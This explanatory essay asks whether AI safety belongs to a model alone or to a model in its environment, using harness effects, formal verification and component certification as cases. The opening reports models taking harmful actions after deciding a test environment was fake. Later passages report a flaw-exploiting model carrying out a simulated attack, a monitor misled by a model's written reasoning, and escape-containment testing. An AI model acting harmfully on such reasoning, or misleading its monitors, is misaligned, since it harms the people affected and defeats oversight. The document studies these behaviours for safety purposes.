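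In every harmful run, Mythos 5 had described something about the situation as fake. In 76 percent of these runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24 percent, it accepted that the computers were real but dismissed the people or organisations on them as bots or actors.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often that nothing was real, and they took fewer severe actions when they did. This suggests two separate improvements, in how the models interpret evidence and in how they act after reaching that conclusion.

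The rates may be a poor guide to behaviour outside tests, because the environment was a simulation, as a model that called it one correctly recognised, and a program was actively trying to provoke the model into misbehaving. Anthropic doesn't know how often real users would create similar conditions. It also expects that more capable models may recognise a test and behave better during it, which would make the measured rate too low, but in this simulation recognising the test apparently made the models behave worse, which would make the rate too high. A developer can't correct for either effect without knowing which is stronger.

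The expected audience also affected how often Mythos 5 showed its disposition to acknowledge possible harm. It did so in 27 percent of its answers when it was told that the answer would be a private note, and in 13 percent otherwise.

The opposite comparison, which keeps the text the same and varies the weights, gives evidence of intrinsic differences. Anthropic gave several models the same transcripts, cut off just before a harmful step. On the Mythos 5 transcript, Opus 5 held back every time, while Mythos 5 did so about 23 percent of the time. On the internal model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back, while Mythos 5 did so about 38 percent of the time. As with the two electric locks, neither model was safer in both situations. These figures are a rough guide at best, because each model continued the transcript for only one turn, and another model had often written the earlier part.

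### The same model in a different harness

A language model needs software around it, called a harness, to play a game or use a computer. The harness sends the model a description of the situation, carries out the action the model chooses, and determines how much of the earlier exchange the model sees on its next turn.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people who solved the same levels. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

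ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, uses its Standard harness to compare models from different companies. That harness lets a model carry forward only the visible notes it decides to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

The two famous scores also differ in another respect. Astra got 62.7 percent at the highest setting for reasoning effort, "max", and 99.9 percent at a lower one, "high". The full results allow fairer comparisons:

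| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The harness matters at every reasoning setting, but least at max. More reasoning helps a great deal in the Standard harness, although, oddly, Astra did better with none than with a little. Extra reasoning makes little difference in the Provider Adapter.

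OpenAI had already argued in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the benchmark's official harness was lowering its models' scores. According to OpenAI, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games.

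OpenAI was testing its own product, and it reported the effect of the two changes together, so one can't tell from the overall scores how much each contributed. It also set its limit at 175,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) rather than 175,000 characters. OpenAI says this makes little difference because most of the text is game grids, in which one character is one token. ARC Prize's own results for Astra are in the same direction as OpenAI's, so the gain is unlikely to have been an artefact of OpenAI's set-up.

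Neither result shows that a disposition is extrinsic. If the component is Astra's weights, every copy, wherever it is, is disposed to score about 63 percent in the Standard harness at max effort and about 99 percent in the Provider Adapter, just as a body is disposed to give one reading on a scale in the Earth's gravity and another in the Moon's. If the component is the weights together with the harness, the two scores belong to different components that are not duplicates. The only extrinsic property here is how well the weights would do in whatever harness they happen to have.

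If the boundary is drawn at the weights, a harness is one more source of inputs, so these results resemble those of the edited transcripts. The resemblance is weaker when the harness does some of the work itself. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness where it could write and run programs, and Astra wrote maze solvers and planning tools for individual games. Those programs run outside the weights, so ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

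Confusing a model's performance with its harness's contribution has already produced one misleading comparison. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's score of 99.9 percent circulated alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW had published the comparison itself. Astra's best score in the Standard harness is 62.7 percent, still about eight times Sol's, but part of the original gap came from the difference in harnesses.

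Either harness is a reasonable choice for puzzle games. In a test for dangerous abilities, however, a developer who used a sparse harness could conclude that a model could not do something it would do easily with the finished product's memory features. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure dangerous abilities, so the gap between harnesses may be larger or smaller in such a test. But a low score is reassuring only when the model is used with the same harness as in the test, or a weaker one.

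### Models working alongside other models

A model's surroundings can also include another model. In the study by Jones and colleagues, the weaker and stronger models had a joint disposition to complete harmful tasks. An inspector who checked the stronger model's answers one at a time could miss it.

Anthropic's reconstruction of the Hugging Face attack included a simulated message board with suggestions from other agents. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38 percent of runs. Each model was tested alone, with the messages as input, so the difference between 0 and 38 percent reflects the models' own dispositions. However, the other agents were only text that the researchers had written. In a real group, each agent's messages would change what the others did next, so testing one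 agent with a fixed set of messages does not establish how the group would behave.

A model that monitors another is a clearer example of a joint disposition. Anthropic has a monitoring system, based partly on Opus 4.8, that reviews transcripts for reckless or destructive behaviour. It would have flagged the Opus 4.7 incident but probably not the Mythos 5 incident, because Mythos 5's written reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake. The same monitor's ability to catch an attack depended on which model it was watching, so a developer who had tested it only on Opus 4.7 would have trusted it too much with Mythos 5.

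## Proofs that a component is safe under assumptions about its environment

Formal verification aims to cover, with a proof, all the situations that tests can only sample. An engineer describes the component, its environment and a desired property in a mathematical language, and then proves that the property holds in every behaviour the description allows. Software usually checks each step of the proof. The result is a claim that component M, running with environment model E, satisfies property G:

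M ∥ E ⊨ G

Here ∥ means "running together with" and ⊨ means "satisfies".

A manufacturer often has to prove something about M before anyone knows what E will be. Computer scientists handle this with the assume-guarantee rule, which uses an assumption A to connect the component to its environment:

- Component premise: M guarantees G whenever A holds, written ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩.
- Surroundings premise: E guarantees A, written ⟨true⟩ E ⟨A⟩.
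- Conclusion: M and E together guarantee G, written ⟨true⟩ M ∥ E ⟨G⟩.

The assumption is on the left and the guarantee is on the right, and "true" on the left means no assumption. The rule has the same form as the argument that a component is safe here, with A as the fixed description of the environment. Only the component premise is about M alone, so the manufacturer can prove it at the factory. Whoever installs M has to establish the premise about the surroundings.

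### A braking controller on dry roads and on snow

Suppose a controller brakes as hard as the tyres allow when its sensor detects a stationary obstacle ahead. The car is travelling at v = 20 m/s (72 km/h), the controller takes t = 0.5 s to react, and the sensor detects obstacles 60 metres away. G is the property that the car stops before it reaches the obstacle. On a level road, the stopping distance is

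d = v·t + v²/(2μg)

The car covers v·t before the brakes come on and v²/(2μg) while braking. The coefficient of friction, μ, measures how well the tyres grip the road, and g is 9.81 m/s².

| Road | μ | Before braking | While braking | Total | Stops within 60 m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.7 | 10 m | 29 m | 39 m | Yes |
| Packed snow | 0.2 | 10 m | 102 m | 112 m | No |

On snow, the car would still be moving at about 14 m/s when it hit the obstacle.

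To find the assumption the proof needs, we require the stopping distance to be at most 60 metres and solve for μ:

1. 10 + 400/(2 × 9.81 × μ) ≤ 60
2. 20.4/μ ≤ 50
3. μ ≥ 0.41 (approximately)

So A is the assumption that μ is at least about 0.41.

The controller runs the same code on both roads. The theorem "if μ is at least 0.41, the car stops in time" is true of both cars, including the one that crashes in the snow. On the snowy road μ is below 0.41, so assumption A is false and the theorem gives no reason to expect the car to stop in time.

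A proof can also fail because its model leaves something out. The formula assumes a level road. On a road that drops one metre in ten, with μ = 0.45, the assumption about friction is true but the car needs about 69 metres to stop. The algebra is correct, but the component premise is false of the real car because A includes no condition on slope. The proof also assumes that the brakes work and that the obstacle isn't moving towards the car. G is also narrower than safety, since a car that stops in time may still cause the driver behind to crash into it.

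### Proving a property for every environment

An engineer might hope to avoid these problems by dropping A and proving G for every environment, a problem computer scientists call module checking. Kupferman and Vardi introduced it in *Module Checking* (1996) with an example of two drinks machines. One machine chooses by itself whether to serve tea or coffee, while the other asks the customer. It is always possible that the first machine will eventually serve tea, but this isn't true of the second, because its customers might all want coffee. The verification tools of the time returned "yes" for both machines because they didn't account for who makes the choice.

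Module checking tests whether a component has a property in every environment. If the property is one that every run must have, such as never hitting an obstacle, existing tools can do this by checking the component with an environment that is free to make any choice, since every other environment allows only some of the same runs. Properties about what remains possible, such as a customer always being able to get tea, are harder to check. In one widely used logic, the computing time for these can grow exponentially with the length of the property's description.

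So computing time is less of an obstacle for the braking controller than the fact that G is false in some environments, such as the snowy road. The engineer could redesign the controller to limit the car's speed, but the limit depends on how slippery a road the proof has to cover.

| Lowest friction the proof covers | Highest speed at which the car stops within 60 m |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 25.5 m/s |
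| 0.41 | 20 m/s |
| 0.2 | 14.4 m/s |
| 0.05 | 7.4 m/s |
| Anything above zero | 0 m/s |

If the proof has to cover every possible road, the car must never move, like the lift controller that kept the doors shut and never moved the lift. The engineer could rule this out by also requiring that the passenger can always reach her destination. But no car could meet that requirement in every environment, because somebody could close all the roads.

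Even "every environment" includes only the environments that the model can represent. In Kupferman and Vardi's drink machine example, customers choose drinks but never unplug the machine, and the definition excludes environments that leave the machine with no possible next step. Abadi and Lamport point out in *Conjoining Specifications* (1995) that no component behaves as intended if its environment is hostile enough. Their example is a circuit designed for inputs of 0 and 1 that receives a voltage halfway between them.

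Module checking is therefore a special case of assume-guarantee reasoning in which A is "true". Kupferman and Vardi's *Module Checking Revisited* extends it to cases where A is some other assumption, for example that a machine selling ham and cheese sandwiches is in a vegetarian village. A proof without such assumptions is most realistic when the environment can affect the component in only a few ways. For example, an engineer may be able to prove that a program won't crash on any message of up to 1,000 bytes, provided the computer itself works.

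### When two components rely on each other

The assumption about the environment may itself depend on the component. Suppose the car's brakes work at full strength only while they are cool, and they stay cool as long as no stop lasts more than five seconds. With cool brakes and μ of at least 0.41, the controller can stop the car from 20 m/s in just under five seconds. The controller therefore keeps stops short if the brakes stay cool, which they do if stops are short. Concluding from this that stops will always be short and the brakes always cool looks circular.

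Abadi and Lamport show when such reasoning is sound. In their example, one process repeatedly sets a variable c to the current value of d, and another repeatedly sets d to the current value of c. Both variables start at 0. Consider two pairs of specifications:

- c is always 0 if d is always 0, and d is always 0 if c is always 0.
- c eventually becomes 1 if d eventually becomes 1, and d eventually becomes 1 if c eventually becomes 1.

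The processes satisfy both pairs, and it follows from the "always 0" pair that both variables stay at 0. But the "eventually 1" pair doesn't guarantee that either variable ever becomes 1, and neither does, because each process keeps copying the other's 0.

"Always 0" can become false only at a particular moment. For the conclusion to fail, one variable would have to change before the other, but each process keeps its variable at 0 until after the other variable has changed, so neither changes. "Eventually 1" does not become false at any particular moment, however long the variables stay at 0. The circular argument therefore works for safety properties in the logician's sense, such as "always 0", but not in general for properties that require something to happen eventually.

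The specification must also be stronger than "if A, then G". A component that violates G today still satisfies that conditional if its environment violates A tomorrow. Abadi and Lamport's *Open Systems in TLA* (1994) instead requires that, for every n, if the environment satisfies A for the first n steps, the component satisfies G for the first n + 1. If two components each guarantee what the other assumes, both guarantees hold at step 1. Whenever both hold for the first n steps, they also hold for the first n + 1, so they hold at every step.

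The argument about the brakes is sound for the same reason, provided the brakes start cool and their temperature at each moment depends only on the braking so far. By contrast, suppose two self-driving cars meet at a junction, and each is required to set off eventually if the other eventually does. Both could satisfy their specifications by waiting forever.

By 1994, Abadi and Lamport had applied their theorem only to toy examples. They thought that most practical work didn't need it, because engineers usually know the whole system and can divide it into parts. Lamport later titled a paper *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*. But the theorem is useful when a manufacturer makes a part without knowing where customers will use it. That is also when a component has to be certified on its own.

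### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), propose similar methods for advanced AI. They want developers of high-risk systems to show that the systems are safe, rather than rely on testers failing to find a problem. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
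- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing how well the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

In the notation above, the AI system is M, the world model is E and the specification is G. Dalrymple and colleagues note that without a world model, a verifier can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs. It could perhaps prove that the system never writes certain words, but not that nobody uses its emails for phishing.

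"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 1, developers train an opaque simulator, while at Level 3 human experts fully audit the model. A Level 4 model comes with a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics. Level 5 has no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. Like module checking, this level has the drawback that few useful systems could meet a demanding specification in every possible world. A developer can combine levels, such as by using a stricter model for a car's sensors than for other drivers.

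One of their examples is a self-driving car whose world model covers the car's other parts, the weather and the people around it. Monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold as the car drives. If they don't, a backup system that relies on weaker assumptions takes over. In the braking example, the backup might slow the car to 14.4 m/s when μ falls to 0.2. But if the car reached the snow at 20 m/s, it would travel about 59 metres, including the half-second delay, before slowing to that speed. Until then it might be unable to stop for an obstacle that came into view. The backup therefore has to start before the car reaches the snow, which is presumably why Dalrymple and colleagues want the monitors to act "predictively".

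They also note that a specification for a whole car can be easier to write than one for each part. "The car never hits a pedestrian" is fairly clear, but nobody has formally defined what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Specifying the whole car makes the guarantee G easier to write, but the difficulty may return in the assumption A. The proof about the braking controller assumes that the sensor detects obstacles at 60 metres, and in a real car, whether that holds might depend on a neural network trained to recognise them.

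The strength of the guarantee depends on how likely the world model is to be right. In a simple case from Dalrymple and colleagues, the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each of n steps. A system that provably satisfies its specification according to the model will satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step lasts a second and ε is one in 10,000, this bound is about 70 percent for one hour and 3 percent for ten hours. If ε is one in a million, the bound for ten hours is about 96 percent. The real chance of success may be much higher, because an error in the model doesn't always cause harm. Estimating ε requires evidence about the world, because it can't be derived from the model.

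### Whether anyone can model people and society

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that formal proofs apply to fully specified rules and symbols, whereas physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of rules. He argues that even with complete rules, engineers would struggle to get accurate enough data about the initial state of the world. In the braking example, the formula for stopping distance is simple, but nobody knows the friction of every metre of road ahead.

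People are harder to model than roads, and Dalrymple and colleagues agree that a model of human behaviour is unlikely to be both highly accurate and understandable. They suggest specifying a set of things each person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. The set must include everything people actually do, but it may also include things they never do. Engineers call such a model a sound over-approximation.

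The difficulty is choosing the set. A pedestrian standing one metre from the car's path could step into it within half a second, before the car brakes. If the model includes this possibility, the proof may succeed only for a car that drives very slowly past every pedestrian, but if the model excludes it, the guarantee may fail when somebody steps out. Car designers can make a reasonable compromise because they know roughly how fast people walk, whereas nobody knows the corresponding limits for how a population might respond to years of conversation with a persuasive AI model. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by one of the proposal's authors, asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology.

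Defenders of the approach have several replies. One, from Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the British research programme in this area, is that the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because the specification may allow some probability of harm. This corrects an exaggeration of the proposal, but a bound on the probability of harm still depends on the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, in which case it must be possible to model the world accurately enough. This doesn't follow, because an AI system could know enough to find one way to cause harm without anyone having a model good enough to rule out every way. In the same way, a burglar needs to find only one unlocked window, while the owner has to check them all. The AI system's knowledge might also be in a form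 that no human expert could audit.

Finally, they argue that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes these explicit. For example, a self-driving car's million test miles without a driver intervening are evidence about future trips only if conditions stay similar, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. But an explicit assumption can still be false. If most of the risk comes from how people behave, even a perfect proof about the AI system may reduce the total risk only slightly.

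Some critics object to the claims made for formal verification more than to the method. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says he likes formal verification but thinks many papers promise too much from it. A commenter responding to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations are feasible. The commenter likes the idea of monitors but says they would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This last point is mistaken, because the guarantee depends on assumptions and the monitors check whether those assumptions still hold.

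The objection is therefore strong against a guarantee that a general-purpose AI model will not harm society, but much weaker against guarantees for narrower systems. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, for instance, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The proof would need a good model of the machine but hardly any model of its users. It would also establish less, since someone could still make those pathogens with a different synthesiser.

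### ARIA's turn to cybersecurity

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, has committed £59 million to this kind of work through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed at first. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were to develop methods to provide such guarantees. One ARIA-funded team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The approach needs narrow world models like these, but they are not yet evidence that a guarantee based on them would hold.

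The plan changed in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that AI models had improved faster than he expected, so the programme no longer needed to develop specialised AI to write the proofs. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for this to tools that any capable AI could use. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as director, gives the further reason that countries had become less likely to agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

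The programme, which is due to end in 2027, now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA dropped a planned call for more projects on physical systems but let the existing ones finish. Its *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, sharing £22 million, on problems including containing AI agents and protecting the code on Android devices. An earlier American military programme, which Ammann cites, gives some reason to expect results. In that programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

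This change moves the work to an area where the environment is easier to describe. A proof about a firewall needs a model of the messages that might reach it, but not of why people send them. At least one sceptical commenter on the defenders' post already thought the plan could help in this area. The change doesn't show that Dickson was right, since ARIA gave other reasons for it.

Security proofs still depend on assumptions about the environment. In a call that opened in September 2026, ARIA asked for software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and a separate team will attack each system. A threat model describes what an attacker can do, so it serves as A. Attackers sometimes do things the threat model doesn't cover. Dalrymple and colleagues report that people have hacked formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.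 The proofs about the software could still have been correct, just as the theorem about the braking controller is still true on snow.

AI can make the premise about the component much easier to establish, because a small, trusted program can check a proof however it was found. It helps less with the premise about the surroundings. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects people's trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so her programme also funds tools to help people examine these. She adds that a regulator or customer who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it applies to the system in front of them.

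## Certifying a component without the system around it

Most product certificates rest on tests, calculations and inspections rather than mathematical proof. Industries in which one company makes a part and another installs it have worked for decades on how to tell whether the part's certificate applies to a particular system. They usually attach conditions to the certificate and make the installer responsible for checking that the system meets them.

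### "Intrinsically safe" equipment

In a refinery, a spark from a faulty temperature sensor could ignite leaking gas. Engineers can prevent this by limiting the energy in the sensor's circuit so that no spark or hot surface in it could ignite the gas. They call such equipment "intrinsically safe". The main standard for it is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 60079-11.

Intrinsic safety sounds like a property of the device alone, and the 2011 edition of IEC's *Explosive atmospheres* encourages this reading by describing equipment whose circuits "themselves are incapable of causing an explosion" in the gas around them. The 2023 edition is more explicit about conditions. Its scope includes circuits that are intrinsically safe only in some circumstances, such as when the equipment runs on its battery with the mains disconnected. It also covers equipment outside the hazardous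 area, because the safety of the circuits inside that area may depend on it.

The markings on a device list some of the conditions. One example, from the South African instrument engineering site instrumentation.co.za, is a temperature transmitter marked "Ex ia IIC T4". The letters "ia" mean it can go in zone 0, where explosive gas is present continuously or for long periods. IIC is the gas group that includes hydrogen, one of the easiest gases to ignite. T4 means no surface gets hotter than 135 °C. Carbon disulphide vapour can ignite at about 100 °C, so a T4 device might ignite it without a spark.

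The transmitter gets its power through a barrier, a device in the control room that limits the voltage, current and power that can reach the hazardous area even during a fault. The transmitter and the barrier each have a certificate with limits on it. Before connecting them, the installer checks that:

- the barrier's maximum output voltage, current and power (Uo, Io and Po) are no higher than the transmitter can safely accept (Ui, Ii and Pi)
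- the capacitance of the transmitter and the cable together is within the limit for the barrier, Ci + Cc ≤ Co
- their inductance is also within its limit, Li + Lc ≤ Lo.

The cable matters because it stores energy, which it can release as a spark if damaged. A capacitance C at voltage U stores ½CU², and a longer cable has more capacitance.

In another example from instrumentation.co.za, a 28-volt barrier in gas group IIC has a Co of 83 nanofarads (nF), of which 63 nF is available for the cable, so the transmitter accounts for the other 20 nF. A typical cable has 95 nF per kilometre, so it can be at most about 660 metres long (63/95 = 0.66 km). If the installation passes all the other checks, the results for three cables are as follows.

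| Cable length | Cable | Cable and transmitter | Stored energy at 28 V | Within 83 nF? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 47.5 nF | 67.5 nF | 26 µJ | Yes |
| 660 m | 62.7 nF | 82.7 nF | 32 µJ | Yes |
| 1,000 m | 95 nF | 115 nF | 45 µJ | No |

All three installations could use perfect duplicates of the same transmitter and barrier, with valid certificates, and the one with the long cable would still fail. It would pass if the gas were in group IIB, which includes ethylene but not hydrogen, because the standard then allows about 650 nF at 28 volts. A barrier's Co comes from a table in the standard, and every 28-volt barrier has the same Co for a given gas group and level of protection. Instrumentation.co.za warns against the common belief that the barrier's design determines it.

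An "intrinsically safe" device is therefore safe in E, where E specifies a gas group, a temperature class and a few electrical limits. Being safe in E is also intrinsic in the philosophers' sense, but it doesn't guarantee that the device is safe where it is installed. The IEC's separate standard for whole systems, *Explosive atmospheres* (2020), takes precedence over the equipment standard where the two conflict, and a third standard covers installation.

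This scheme works well because engineers can describe the relevant surroundings with a few numbers. Capacitances also add up simply, so an installer can work out whether two parts are safe together without retesting either.

### Parts for cars that nobody has designed yet

Cars can fail in too many ways for a short list of limits to cover. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, normally starts with the whole vehicle. Engineers work out what could go wrong, set safety goals and derive requirements for each part from them. A company that makes chips for many carmakers can't do this because it doesn't know which cars the chips will go into.

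The standard lets such a company develop a "safety element out of context", which has its own clause in the guidance that ISO (2012) published with the standard. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, from a chip maker's safety manual, defines it as a safety-related element developed without a specific vehicle system in mind. The work proceeds roughly like this:

1. The supplier assumes a use for the part, the hazards involved and a safety integrity level, from A (least demanding) to D.
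2. It derives requirements for the part from these assumptions.
3. It develops the part and gathers evidence that the part meets the requirements.
4. It lists the assumptions in a safety manual.
5. The integrator, the company that builds the part into a system, checks them against the actual vehicle.

The certification firm Intertek (2026) distinguishes assumptions of use, such as timing and safety mechanisms elsewhere in the vehicle, from assumptions of environment, such as electrical interfaces and operating limits. The supplier's validation shows only that the part meets its requirements "under the assumed context", so a certificate based on that validation applies only in that context.

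Suppose a chip controls a power-steering motor. If the chip develops a memory fault, it detects the fault within 20 milliseconds, and the car's other electronics then need 50 milliseconds to cut power to the motor. The supplier assumed that the car could tolerate a fault for 100 milliseconds before anyone was in danger, so the 70-millisecond total is acceptable. If another car has a more powerful motor and can tolerate a fault for only 60 milliseconds, an identical chip with the same certificate would be too slow.

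Microchip requires integrators to fulfil every assumption of use in its manual. Renesas, another chip maker, says a mismatch triggers an impact analysis. The engineers may find the difference harmless, or they may have to change the chip or the car. In the steering example, they could fit electronics that cut the power within 40 milliseconds.

The integrator can check only the assumptions that the supplier wrote down. The specification of the Ariane unit, for example, did not include the flight path for which the unit was suitable. Renesas says that compiling the assumptions properly is a challenge because they can cover so much. Covering every possible use is also laborious, as McDermid and colleagues found with the electric motor. A supplier can reduce this work by separating assumptions that must hold in every car from those that matter only for certain uses.

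### Reusable software on aircraft

American aviation rules put even less weight on approval out of context. *Reusable Software Components*, an advisory circular that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still lists as active, describes how software makers can get credit for reusing components such as an operating system. Following the circular is voluntary. Its method builds on DO-178B, an industry standard that lists objectives for airborne software.

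According to the FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), the agency issues an acceptance letter for a component only after approving a real product that uses it. The letter must emphasise that acceptance in one project "is not approval in any other project".

For each objective in DO-178B, the developer claims full, partial or no credit and states its assumptions. Full credit means the integrator has nothing left to do for that objective, but the credit lapses if an assumption is false. One assumption might be that the compiler and its settings stay the same. A compiler translates source code into the instructions that a processor runs, so two aircraft with identical source code may run different programs if their compilers or settings differ.

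The component's developer usually can't complete the following work, so the integrator has to address it for each new system:

- timing and memory, because the component now shares a processor with other programs
- data coupling and control coupling, meaning how the component and the other programs affect each other's data and the order in which they run
- integration with the new hardware, and responses to unexpected inputs
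- partitions that stop a fault in one program from spreading
- bench, ground and flight tests, including pilots' evaluations of effects on the flight deck.

Much of the evidence that carries over to a new system is about the component itself, such as its design documents and some of its test results. How much testing to repeat depends on what has changed. The integrator has to check functions left over from the component's first application especially carefully, to make sure that nothing can activate them by accident. The alignment software on Ariane 5 was similarly left over from Ariane 4.

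If anyone modifies the component, the FAA's acceptance letter no longer covers it, and an impact analysis determines what to retest. The circular gives some rough thresholds for this, such as less than 5 percent of memory or 10 percent of processing time left in reserve. The developer keeps a list of everyone who uses the component, so that it can warn the makers of other aircraft when a problem appears on one. If the FAA orders a correction to any system that contains the component, the component may lose its reusable status everywhere.

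### Machine learning with a fixed purpose

Engineers have extended these methods to AI components that have one job. The University of York's AMLAS guidance (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers a model trained for a particular purpose, such as recognising pedestrians. Its SACE guidance (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole autonomous system. Both lead to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties to deployment "in a given context".

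In an AMLAS safety case, the developers claim that the model meets its safety requirements in a defined environment. McDermid and colleagues reproduce the argument structure, which includes an explicit assumption that the engineers responsible for the whole system have identified those requirements correctly. The developers provide evidence about the training data, the choice of model and its performance, and verification has to be independent of development.

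For example, if a car's brakes need 60 metres to stop it, the model might have to detect pedestrians at 60 metres. If the carmaker later fitted weaker brakes that need 80 metres, the old evidence about the model would still be correct but no longer enough to show that the car is safe.

The safety case for the whole system makes one claim about the defined operating context and another that the system remains safe enough outside it. The second claim covers situations that most component certificates leave to the installer, such as a car approved for dry roads being driven on snow.

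ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, addresses AI in road vehicles and supplements ISO 26262. It covers training data and monitoring after release. Like AMLAS, it derives safety requirements for the AI component from those of the vehicle function. This approach needs a function to start from, which the developer of a general-purpose language model doesn't have.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act deals with this difficulty by attaching some duties to models and others to systems. Developers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models. If a model has "systemic risk", the developer must also evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic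 operations. This threshold depends on how much computation went into training the model, not on where people use it.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems depend mainly on intended purpose. A system that screens job applicants usually counts as high-risk, whereas one that suggests recipes does not, even if both use the same weights. A company that makes a low-risk system high-risk by changing its intended purpose takes on a provider's duties, so the Act treats a new purpose somewhat as the FAA treats a new aircraft.

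As of December 2026, EU law requires developers to test the most powerful general-purpose models, but most of its checks on particular high-risk uses have not yet taken effect. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, though developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start that month, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

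Even the duties on models take some account of a model's surroundings. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced in May 2026, explains how the company plans to comply with the EU rules and a similar California law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will review at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. An integration can be as simple as a connection to a company's email, which leaves the model's weights unchanged.

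### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

The incidents of July 2026 showed that a model can be dangerous before anyone deploys it. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI admits that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

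The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines in three areas:

- Alignment training: developers avoid rewarding a model for exploiting flaws in its tasks, and track how often it recognises that it is being tested.
- Containment: teams attack the test environment using versions of the model saved during the training run, and close any gaps they find.
- Monitoring: a live system looks for misaligned actions, alerts someone on call and can automatically pause the run.

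Containment is a joint disposition of the model and its test environment, so a model that becomes more capable during training could escape from an environment that contained an earlier version of it. The developer therefore has to keep repeating the containment test during training.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers would review each safety case and any of them could veto the run. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model, for example to generate training data or grade other models. This resembles the FAA's list of everyone who uses a component. Tracing matters because a misaligned model may already have influenced its successors.

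The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but in November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the approach to deployment. The company says it now reviews both the model and its safeguards before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. During training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on isolation and monitoring, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. As a model gains broader access, alignment and controls in the surrounding system matter more. A review at one stage therefore can't replace a review at the next, even if the weights stay the same.

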